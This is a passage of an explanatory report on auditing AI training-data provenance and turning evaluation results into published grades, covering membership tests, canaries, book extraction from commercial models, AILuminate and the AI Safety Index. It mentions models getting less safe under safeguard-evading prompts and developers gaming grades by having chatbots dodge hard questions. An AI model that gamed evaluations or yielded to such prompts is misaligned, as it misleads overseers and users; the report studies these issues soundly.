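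The lab can easily measure how often the test wrongly flags other texts that the developer can't have used, but that rate can differ from the chance of wrongly flagging the text in question. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example. Suppose a model trained without a particular book has a 50% chance of predicting it perfectly, through some quirk of training, but always predicts other unseen texts badly. A lab that tried the test on a thousand other unseen texts would find no false positives, yet the test would have a 50% chance of wrongly accusing the developer over this book. With only one model to examine, the lab can't rule out such a quirk.

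### Substitutes for the missing model

For comparison, researchers have often used texts published after the developer stopped collecting data. The publisher could compare the model's loss on the 2022 and 2026 editions of its textbook. But the later edition discusses new drugs and guidelines, which the model would predict badly whether or not it had seen the earlier edition. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which simple programs told the older and newer texts apart better than the membership tests did, without using the model.

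A narrower window of dates reduces this problem. One group compared scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after, and simple programs could no longer tell them apart. However, if the developer last copied the publisher's website a year before the cutoff, the test would find nothing, even if the developer had used everything the publisher had released by then. Stated cutoff dates can also be wrong, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material.

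Unpublished drafts have the advantage of sharing a published text's author and subject, but the published text is usually more polished, which may make it easier to predict. A more serious problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every page of the Harry Potter books from its training data, its model would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because it would have learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites. Lecture notes and health websites could have the same effect for a well-known medical textbook.

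Researchers have since made several attempts to rescue the method. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) replaces drafts with new text that an AI model writes in the author's style. It finds that even a random selection of one blogger's posts can differ measurably from the posts used in training, which shows how sensitive these comparisons are. Its method corrects for differences between real and generated text, although the paper notes that generating the text may introduce more differences. Even a perfect imitation would not solve the Harry Potter problem, because nobody would have quoted or reviewed it.

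*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims to pick out a set of training texts while controlling the risk of false identifications. That could help a lab that screens thousands of texts, but a guarantee about the whole set gives less assurance about any single book in it.

Other papers give more reasons to doubt these tests. According to *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), standard tests can't distinguish training on an exact text from training on close variants of it. This matters if the developer had a licence for the textbook's fifth edition but not its sixth. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that a developer can also undermine current tests by paraphrasing texts before training. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) warns that a disgruntled author could plant text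 on the web that makes a test wrongly implicate an honest developer.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, try to get round paraphrasing by testing for a whole collection of texts. They study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They have the model generate many texts and check whether these resemble the collection in content and word choice. In their medical example, a model fine-tuned on 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors kept some of the collection's distinctive vocabulary even after paraphrasing, while an ordinary membership test pointed to the wrong dataset. However, the comparison was with conversations written by ChatGPT, which are quite different from real ones. It would be harder to tell two online clinics apart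 if their doctors wrote similarly.

### An experiment with the missing model

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on a set of documents with one trained without them, which outsiders normally can't do. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its data and training method. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and inserted the chosen documents while repeating a late stage of the model's training. The institute's own version served as the model trained without them, because it was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

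Even this nearly ideal comparison rarely identified individual documents. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the basic test caught 3.8% of new documents that the model had seen once. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of document caught 31.4%. If a lab ran the basic test on 1,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, it would flag about four of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so roughly two thirds of the flagged documents would be false positives.

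The experiment also shows why a matched comparison matters. Training on scientific papers made the model better at predicting similar papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, and this gain was larger than the extra gain from inserting a paper. A lab that only compared the two models' losses could easily mistake familiarity with a subject for training on a particular paper.

The test did much better with collections. Thirteen matched pairs gave it an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Repetition also helped, and the test caught most papers that the model had seen four to eight times. A publisher with hundreds of articles is therefore better placed than one with a single book, but it would need a close reference model and similar articles that the developer could not have seen. An independent rerun of the training worked almost as well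 as the exact comparison, requiring 14 pairs, while an earlier public version of the model required 87. Commercial developers rarely publish enough for anyone to attempt such a rerun. The detection rates come from one small model and may well be higher for large ones.

### Random strings planted in advance

A publisher can avoid the missing-model problem by planting canaries. A canary is a random string placed in a document so that later training on the document can be detected. For each article, the publisher draws a string at random from a large set, such as the million numbers from 000000 to 999999, and hides it in the web page's code, where software that collects training data will find it but readers won't. The publisher records the draw, ideally with a third party, to show that it didn't choose the string afterwards.

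The lab later calculates the model's loss on every possible string in the same position and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer did not train on the true string, the model can't favour it except by luck. Some ten strings have to occupy the top ten places, and the publisher was equally likely to have drawn any of the million. The chance that the true string is among those ten is therefore at most 10/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. In general,

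false positive rate ≤ k / N,

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest rank that the lab accepts as evidence. The lab doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw. This is why Zhang and colleagues consider the test sound. It requires a uniformly random draw, and the string must not influence what anyone else writes, which is why the publisher hides it.

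The lab has to account for how many tests it runs. If it checks 1,000 articles, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1%. The lab can also combine weak results. If the model wasn't trained on the strings, each true string has an even chance of ranking in the top half. The chance that at least 70 out of 100 would do so by luck is only about 1 in 25,000, so the lab could find evidence of training even if no single string ranked near the top.

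Canaries work only for text that the publisher marks before the developer collects it. A textbook that has been on the web since 2019 without a canary contains no random string to test for, and the publisher can't now invent a million alternatives that it was equally likely to have printed. Adding a canary today can reveal only future copying. If the canary is hidden in a web page's code, a developer can remove it and still train on the visible article, so a developer may have used the article even if the test finds no canary. If another website copied the article with its canary, a positive result would show that the string was in the training data but not which site it came from.

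Another obstacle is that commercial models usually don't give outsiders the token probabilities needed to calculate the loss. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) introduces marks that a lab can check using only a model's written answers. Each mark is a two-part sequence of invisible characters. The lab gives the model the first part and counts how often it produces the second. It then repeats the test with marks that the publisher generated but never used, and ranks the results. In the paper's tests, the method detected 96.7% of cases with no false positives.

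The marks survived six standard programs for cleaning training data, but a developer looking for them could remove them. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models with about seven billion parameters, and in one of their main results, marked documents made up 4% of the fine-tuning data. That share is plausible for a company fine-tuning a chatbot on a few medical collections. In the first, much larger stage of training, one publisher's articles would be a tiny fraction of the data, and the marks would probably be much harder to detect.

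A watermark spreads the signal through the wording of the text. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then writes or rewrites the text to use slightly more green ones. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour green words too. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a test can detect this preference with high confidence when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. The method is better suited to a company that publishes machine-written text than to a medical publisher, which would not want software to change the wording of a dosing instruction.

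### Books recovered from commercial models

A lab doesn't need a canary to show that a model was trained on a book if the model reproduces several pages almost word for word. A passage can plausibly continue in so many ways that a model is very unlikely to produce a long match by chance. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate that even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would produce 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

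Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
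|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

As a check, the researchers also tried to recover text from a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and got nothing. This makes the long passages hard to explain except by training on the text.

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. These results don't show that the developers had not used those books, or that OpenAI had used only 4% of this one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues note that a refusal doesn't show that the model has not memorised the rest. They used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. All four models are now old, and a lab would have to repeat the work on current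 ones.

Open models provide more direct evidence that failure to recover a book means little. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 of them on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. The books that researchers recover tend to be famous ones, which are quoted and copied many times online. The publisher's textbook is much less famous, so a lab could easily fail to recover it even if the developer had trained on every page.

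A positive result shows that the passage was in the training data, but not whether the developer took it from a pirated file, a licensed copy or someone else's website. A good summary of a book does not count as recovery, because a model can learn the plot from an encyclopedia.

Weak standards for a match can make recovery look far more common than it is. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. That paper's main measure counted any five consecutive words that matched, though a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily occur by chance. It pooled matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, so the model might write 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts included detailed summaries that could reveal some of the wording, and the paper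 did not run the same test on a book that the model could not have seen. Cooper helped write both of the book studies above and so has an interest in defending the stricter method, but the criticism is sound. Cooper accepts that the paper also recovered some passages of hundreds of words. People considering lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence, so the objection matters outside research.

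A lab that recovers part of a textbook from a model should publish the length of the longest matching passage, the number of attempts and the result for a comparison book, because readers can learn very little from a percentage alone.

### Checking a developer's training log

None of these tests can show that a list of training data is complete. For that the lab needs a developer that cooperates, preferably from before training begins. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer hand over a full record of the training. It would include the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The lab could then make three kinds of check:

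- **The order of the data.** The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it to generate the model's random starting point and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data would produce a completely different order. It is therefore very hard for the developer to finish training and then invent a cleaner dataset that fits the finished model.
- **Fresh memories.** A model predicts data especially well just after training on it. The lab tests a small sample from each stretch of training and checks that this effect appears at the right checkpoint. This can reveal made-up checkpoints and data that the developer listed but skipped.
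- **Retraining.** The lab repeats selected stretches of training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the developer's. A large difference suggests that the developer used data it did not list.

The first two checks add about 1.3% to the computing needed for training if the lab samples 1% of the data. Retraining takes more computing on top of that, so the lab can do it for only a few stretches. If the developer had hidden the textbook in one of 1,000 stretches and the lab retrained 20 at random, it would have only a 2% chance of including the right one. An unusually large change between two checkpoints can point to a suspicious stretch, but a single book would hardly cause one. The smallest addition in the experiments was roughly 180 books of 100,000 words each, or 5% of a stretch of about 490 million tokens. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright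 violations.

The experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and models of up to one billion, which are tiny by current standards. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training. The lab would also need access to the developer's data and model, and hardware that could repeat parts of the training.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would deal with the secrecy problem. This cryptographic method lets a developer prove a statement about its data or model without revealing either. The developer first publishes a commitment, a digital seal that keeps it from changing the data or the model's weights later. It then produces a proof that anyone can check quickly.

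Proving that every step of training followed from the sealed data would be the strongest evidence, but it is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment would take more than six months, and each step for a large language model would take far longer. Liang and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for large language models with current techniques.

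Researchers have therefore looked for something easier to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes adapter fine-tuning as the natural starting point, because the developer trains only a small add-on and leaves the large model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step for this kind of training, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone can check it in less than a fifth of a second. Other groups should confirm these figures before a lab relies on them, partly because the paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

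*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) skips the individual steps and links a model to a dataset signed by an authority such as a hospital. Producing the proof takes less than a second. The proof is meant to show that the model could not have reached its final state without the signed data. It does not show that the developer used no other data, which is what a publisher worried about a pirated textbook would want to know.

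Liang and colleagues' method works on larger models because it proves how a finished model performs rather than how the developer trained it. The developer seals the model, the lab then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof does not directly show what the model was trained on, but a lab could combine it with canaries. If a publisher had marked its articles with a canary string, the lab could ask for proven losses on that string and 999 alternatives, without seeing the model. With a separate proof for each string, this would take about a day and a half for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the model had not been trained on the articles, the true string would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

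Even a perfect proof of training would not show who held the rights to the data, so someone would still have to check the contracts. A proof of fine-tuning also covers only the last stage of training. If the pharmacy's supplier had fine-tuned a rented model on licensed leaflets, it could prove that it had used only those leaflets at that stage, but the textbook might still be in the original model's training data.

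## Combining results into a published grade

Suppose the lab has tested two chatbots that the pharmacy chain could buy. Chatbot X answered 90% of customers' questions correctly, but the lab could trace 30% of a sample of its model's training documents to a valid licence or the public domain. Chatbot Y answered 70% correctly, and the lab could trace 60% of the documents sampled for it. The chain wants a single grade for each chatbot. The lab has to weight the two results, put them on a common scale, decide what to do when a result is missing, and set the boundaries between grades. Any of these decisions can change which chatbot gets the better grade.

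### Weights

| Rule | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 65 |
| 70% accuracy, 30% provenance | 72 | 67 |
| Weakest area only | 30 | 60 |

The two chatbots tie when accuracy counts for exactly 60%. The correct weight depends on what the reader cares about, so no test can find it. A patient asking about a dose may care only about accuracy, while a medical publisher may care mainly about provenance. The lab can help both readers by printing the threshold beside the ranking, for example "X ranks first if accuracy counts for more than 60%."

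Any ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Grading by the weakest area prevents this, so it suits a buyer who would refuse a chatbot trained mostly on unlicensed books, however accurate it was. But only the lowest score counts, so a chatbot with 31 in both areas would beat X. A compromise is to set a minimum for each area and, for each chatbot that meets both, average its two scores.

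Equal category weights can still give individual test questions very unequal influence. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranks models with its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and publishes the weights in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) count for 25% each, but the tests within them differ greatly in size. One of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science affects a model's index as much as about 21 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond. Accuracy on a set of 3,000 factual questions counts for 10% of the index, so a ten-point gain there raises the index by only one point. A pharmacy that chose its chatbot by this index would be judging it mostly on skills the pharmacy doesn't need.

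The type of average also affects the grade. On 1 December 2026 the same company launched a Safety Index, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that refusals carry more weight because the harms are so serious. Suppose a lab gave refusals two thirds of the weight in an ordinary average. A model that refused everything would score 67 and beat one that scored 65 on both measures. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give the model that refused everything zero.

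### Scales and missing results

A percentage point of accuracy isn't inherently worth the same as a percentage point of provenance, and some results, such as chess-style ratings, aren't percentages at all. A common solution is to rescale each area so that the worst product tested gets 0 and the best gets 100. Suppose accuracy among the tested chatbots runs from 65% to 90%, and provenance from 0% to 100%. X then gets 100 for accuracy and Y gets 20, while their provenance scores stay the same. With equal weights, X leads by 65 to 40, although Y was ahead before the rescaling.

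If the lab then tests a chatbot that is right only 10% of the time, Y's accuracy score jumps from 20 to 75 and Y leads again, by 67.5 to 65, even though neither X nor Y has changed. The lab can prevent this by fixing both ends of each scale before it tests anything.

Missing results cause a similar problem. Suppose a third chatbot, Z, is right 80% of the time, but its developer won't show the lab any training data. With equal weights and the original percentages, Z could finish first, second or third:

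| Treatment of the missing provenance score | Z's total | Z's place |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out and use accuracy alone | 80 | First |
| Use the average of X and Y, which is 45 | 62.5 | Second |
| Count it as zero | 40 | Third |

The first treatment rewards secrecy. The last gives a secretive developer the same score as one the lab has caught using only unlicensed data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids the problem by grading disclosure, which works as long as nobody reads the result as a grade for the data. For Z, the lab should probably publish the accuracy score with the words "provenance not assessed: developer refused access" and give no overall grade. The refusal should be as prominent as the grade would have been. Otherwise, developers with bad data will learn to refuse.

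### Grade boundaries

Suppose an A starts at 80% accuracy, and two chatbots score 81% and 79% on 1,000 questions each. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the lab can't tell which chatbot is better, but one gets an A and the other a B. If the first chatbot's true accuracy is 81%, it would still score below 80% on about one test in five. A chatbot that scores 96% would get the same A as the one that scored 81%, although chance can't explain a 15-point gap.

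A lab that wants to use letter grades can print the score and its interval beside each one, and mark a result as "A/B" when the interval crosses a boundary. It could also give an A only when the whole interval lies above the boundary. That makes undeserved As rare, but a chatbot only slightly better than the boundary would usually miss an A unless the lab asked many more questions.

### AILuminate: grades relative to other models

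MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots with a benchmark called AILuminate. The test covers 12 kinds of harmful response, including hate, encouragement of self-harm and help with violent crime. MLCommons says the test has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for official testing. A group of AI models marks each response as violating the rules or not.

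The grade depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that MLCommons takes the two best performers among small open models, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. The last column of this table shows the boundaries if the reference violated the rules in 2% of its responses:

| Grade | Violating responses | With a reference of 2% |
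|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

A grade of "Good" therefore means a system is about as safe as the better small open models, though people can easily take it to mean the system is safe. In the example, a chatbot could give almost 360 violating responses to 12,000 prompts and still be graded Good. MLCommons warns in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade doesn't mean a system is "risk free".

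The pharmacy could also mistake a good grade for evidence that the chatbot's medical advice is accurate. One of the 12 categories is specialised advice, which includes medical advice, but a response violates it mainly by giving advice without a disclaimer. *AILuminate* lists inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover. A chatbot that told a customer to take twice the correct dose and then to consult a doctor might well pass.

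Because the scale is relative, a chatbot's grade can change even if the chatbot stays the same. If small open models improve and the reference rate falls from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that still violates the rules in 2% of responses drops from Good to Fair. MLCommons wants expectations to rise in this way, but a reader comparing grades from different years needs the underlying percentages.

Errors by the automatic grader also affect the result. MLCommons designed its grader to miss as few violations as possible, and as a result it often flags harmless responses. *AILuminate* acknowledges that the resulting error band can span several grades, but argues that the same bias in the reference substantially reduces the effect. That is true for chatbots close to the reference. For others, shared false alarms make everyone look more alike. Suppose the grader catches every violation but also flags 3% of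 harmless responses, and the reference's true rate is 1%:

| True rate | True multiple of the reference | Measured multiple | Grade deserved | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.83 | Very Good | Good |
| 4% | 4 | 1.73 | Poor | Fair |

Unless people checked the flagged responses, this grader would give even a perfect chatbot a measured rate of 3%, far above the 0.1% needed for Excellent. The 3% is hypothetical, but any false alarm rate above 0.1% would also rule out the top grade.

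MLCommons has public results for English and French. Each test is a single prompt and response, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good under ordinary conditions, but all the models tested became less safe when testers used prompts designed to get round their safeguards. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for such attacks, but it is still a draft and its results omit the models' names.

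In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced plans for a simpler grade, a "risk label" that would make AILuminate results usable by buyers and other non-specialists. Google and Microsoft back the programme, and AILuminate has graded models from both, so the label should come with the same disclosures as any other paid test. It should also show the percentage of violating responses, because a buyer deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough needs to know how often it fails, and a comparison with small open models doesn't provide that.

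### The AI Safety Index: grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of chatbots. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, using the same written standards for every company. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

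Letters correspond to numbers as in American universities, where a C+ is 2.3 and a B- is 2.7. The institute rounds down, so a company gets the highest letter that its score has fully reached. The last column here shows what each company would have received if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
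| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine grades would rise, and one company would fail instead of three. Neither rule is wrong, but a headline about three failing companies would be accurate under only one of them.

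OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If four experts had graded each area, just two of them could have closed that gap by each raising one grade a single step, such as from C to C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but the fall to C is weak evidence that its conduct got worse, because the institute also added two indicators and a new expert.

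The experts could use their own judgement to weight the indicators within an area, for example by discounting a long policy that commits the company to nothing. As a result, two experts could agree on all the evidence and still give different grades. The six areas count equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks only four.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, though people often misread them as a guide to which chatbot is safest. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results. Meta ranks above Alibaba Cloud overall, but Alibaba Cloud did better in the area that contains those benchmarks, with a C- to Meta's D-. Another area covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, and no company got more than a D+ in it. Those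 grades matter a great deal for judging a company, but a pharmacy can learn little from them about the advice its customers would get. None of the indicators covers the origin of training data.

Missing information also affects the grades. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably disagree with that policy and lose credit for not endorsing the statement.

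Neither scorecard can replace the other. A chatbot could earn a Very Good from AILuminate even if its company had no plan for serious accidents, and a company could rank first in the index even if its cheapest chatbot gave dangerous advice.

### What to publish beside a grade

A reader can check a grade only if the lab publishes what went into it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects this information from public sources and displays it beside each score. The system is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

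A card first identifies exactly what the score measures. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" turns out to concern its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The card then covers four matters:

- whether it gives the settings that someone else would need to repeat the test;
- how much of the benchmark's documentation exists, including its purpose and known limits;
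- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score;
- whether other reports of the same score disagree, and what they did differently.

Specialists can see the full settings, while other readers get a short summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. The system assigns no grades of its own, so it avoids the problems of setting weights and grade boundaries.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of publicly reported results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing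 to compare it with. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5%.

The last figure comes from a small part of the collection, and the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of those disagreements may be noise. Another finding, that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the system looks for, needs more caution. Reuel and colleagues fill in much of that documentation from automatically generated records, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark therefore had no such record, and its low score may partly reflect gaps in the collection. The missing settings are better evidence of poor reporting, especially where outsiders reported some settings and developers reported none.

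A lab that gives a combined grade also has to publish the weights, the ends of each scale, the grade boundaries and how it treats missing results. The entry for chatbot X might read: "X scored 90% for accuracy and 30% for provenance. With equal weights, its overall score is 60 out of 100, which places it second of two. It would rank first if accuracy counted for more than 60% of the grade." A publisher and a patient could each draw their own conclusion from these three sentences.

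### Whether published results change what companies do

A scorecard can help buyers even if companies ignore it, but many supporters also hope it will make companies improve. The most direct evidence so far is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on them. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

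The study counted a response only if the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would count as not having responded, so the 86% is not the share of risks that companies ignored. But outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so scorecard readers can't rely on one. The researchers found that governments had made some policy use of only 40 of 211 adverse findings, and had taken binding action in just one case.

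The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those regulators use for food, drugs and transport. A testing lab can't force a company to fix anything, but it can give each company a month to reply, print the reply beside the grade or note that there was none, and retest on a date fixed in advance.

Grades seem to get some companies to disclose more. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered the AI Safety Index survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition. Five answered again in 2026, though xAI stopped. There is less evidence that grades affect safety itself. According to the 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models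 came close to certain danger limits. Low grades did not prevent this, though they may have slowed it.

### Restaurants in Los Angeles

Research on restaurant hygiene grades gives some idea of what to expect from published grades for AI models. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that restaurants' inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. The fall in illness was too large to come only from customers moving to cleaner restaurants, so the restaurants themselves seem to have become cleaner.

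For years this was a standard example of how publishing grades can protect people, but its most important result, a reported 20% fall in hospital admissions, has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined it with more hospital data, a new set of reported illnesses and an improved method, and no longer found the fall. One problem was that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards with or without the cards.

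Ho and colleagues challenge the effect on illness, so grades may have raised inspection scores without making anyone healthier. For AI, the scorecard corresponds to the inspection score, and harm to users corresponds to hospital admissions. Developers will probably improve on whatever the scorecard measures. To find out whether its grades protect customers, the lab would have to measure harm separately, for example by counting the wrong doses that pharmacists catch each month, and compare the graded chatbots with ungraded ones over the same period.

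The restaurant cards also had advantages that an AI scorecard lacks. Diners saw the card at the door while deciding whether to go in, and nearly all diners want a clean kitchen. In Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warns against expecting the same effect from grades for health insurers, because some customers want low costs and others want the best care at any price. Insurers might also try to raise their grades even where the criteria were wrong for their customers. Chatbots are more like insurers in this respect, since a programmer, a patient and a publisher want different things from them. Separate grades for accuracy and provenance would probably work better than one overall grade, and the pharmacy could show the accuracy grade beside the box where customers type their questions.

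### Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania

Grades can also do harm. In the 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on the results of heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied how the report cards affected older patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but care used more resources overall and patients had worse health outcomes, particularly the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

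Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest patients, the rate falls to 1% without any improvement in skill. Report cards can adjust for how ill the patients are, but a surgeon who knows more about a patient than the adjustment captures still has a reason to refuse the riskiest cases.

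Keeping the results private might remove the incentive, but it could also remove the benefit. Healthcare Economist (2012), a health policy blog, reviews this study and a later one by Chen and Meinecke and concludes that only public report cards affect quality and providers' choice of patients.

A developer can improve a chatbot's grade by having it avoid hard questions, much as a doctor can improve a grade by avoiding the sickest patients. If a pharmacy chatbot is graded on the share of its answers that are wrong, for example, the developer can make it decline questions about children, pregnancy or combinations of several drugs. The customers who ask those questions may need help the most, and some will turn to a worse source. The developer could also withdraw the chatbot from languages in which it scores badly.

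Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm because they studied patients at risk of needing heart surgery, including those who never had an operation. Statistics on operations alone would have made the hospitals look better. The lab should likewise include everyone who asked the chatbot a question, and report how many people the chatbot turned away and on which subjects. It should also follow up with a sample of the people turned away to find out whether they got the right answer elsewhere.

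## Deciding when AI is mature enough for pass-or-fail standards

A grade lets each buyer decide how good a product needs to be, while a pass-or-fail standard sets one threshold for everyone. A regulator may then ban products that fail, an insurer may refuse to cover them, and a court may accept a pass as evidence that the maker took care. A bad standard can therefore do more damage than a bad scorecard. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

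### Three meanings of maturity

People who call AI too immature for certification may mean the product, the measurement or the institutions. A product is mature when its design has settled and its makers know how it fails. Measurement is mature when different labs get the same result for the same product and that result predicts how the product performs in use. Institutions are mature when a written standard exists, accredited testers can apply it, and somebody is liable if a certificate is wrong.

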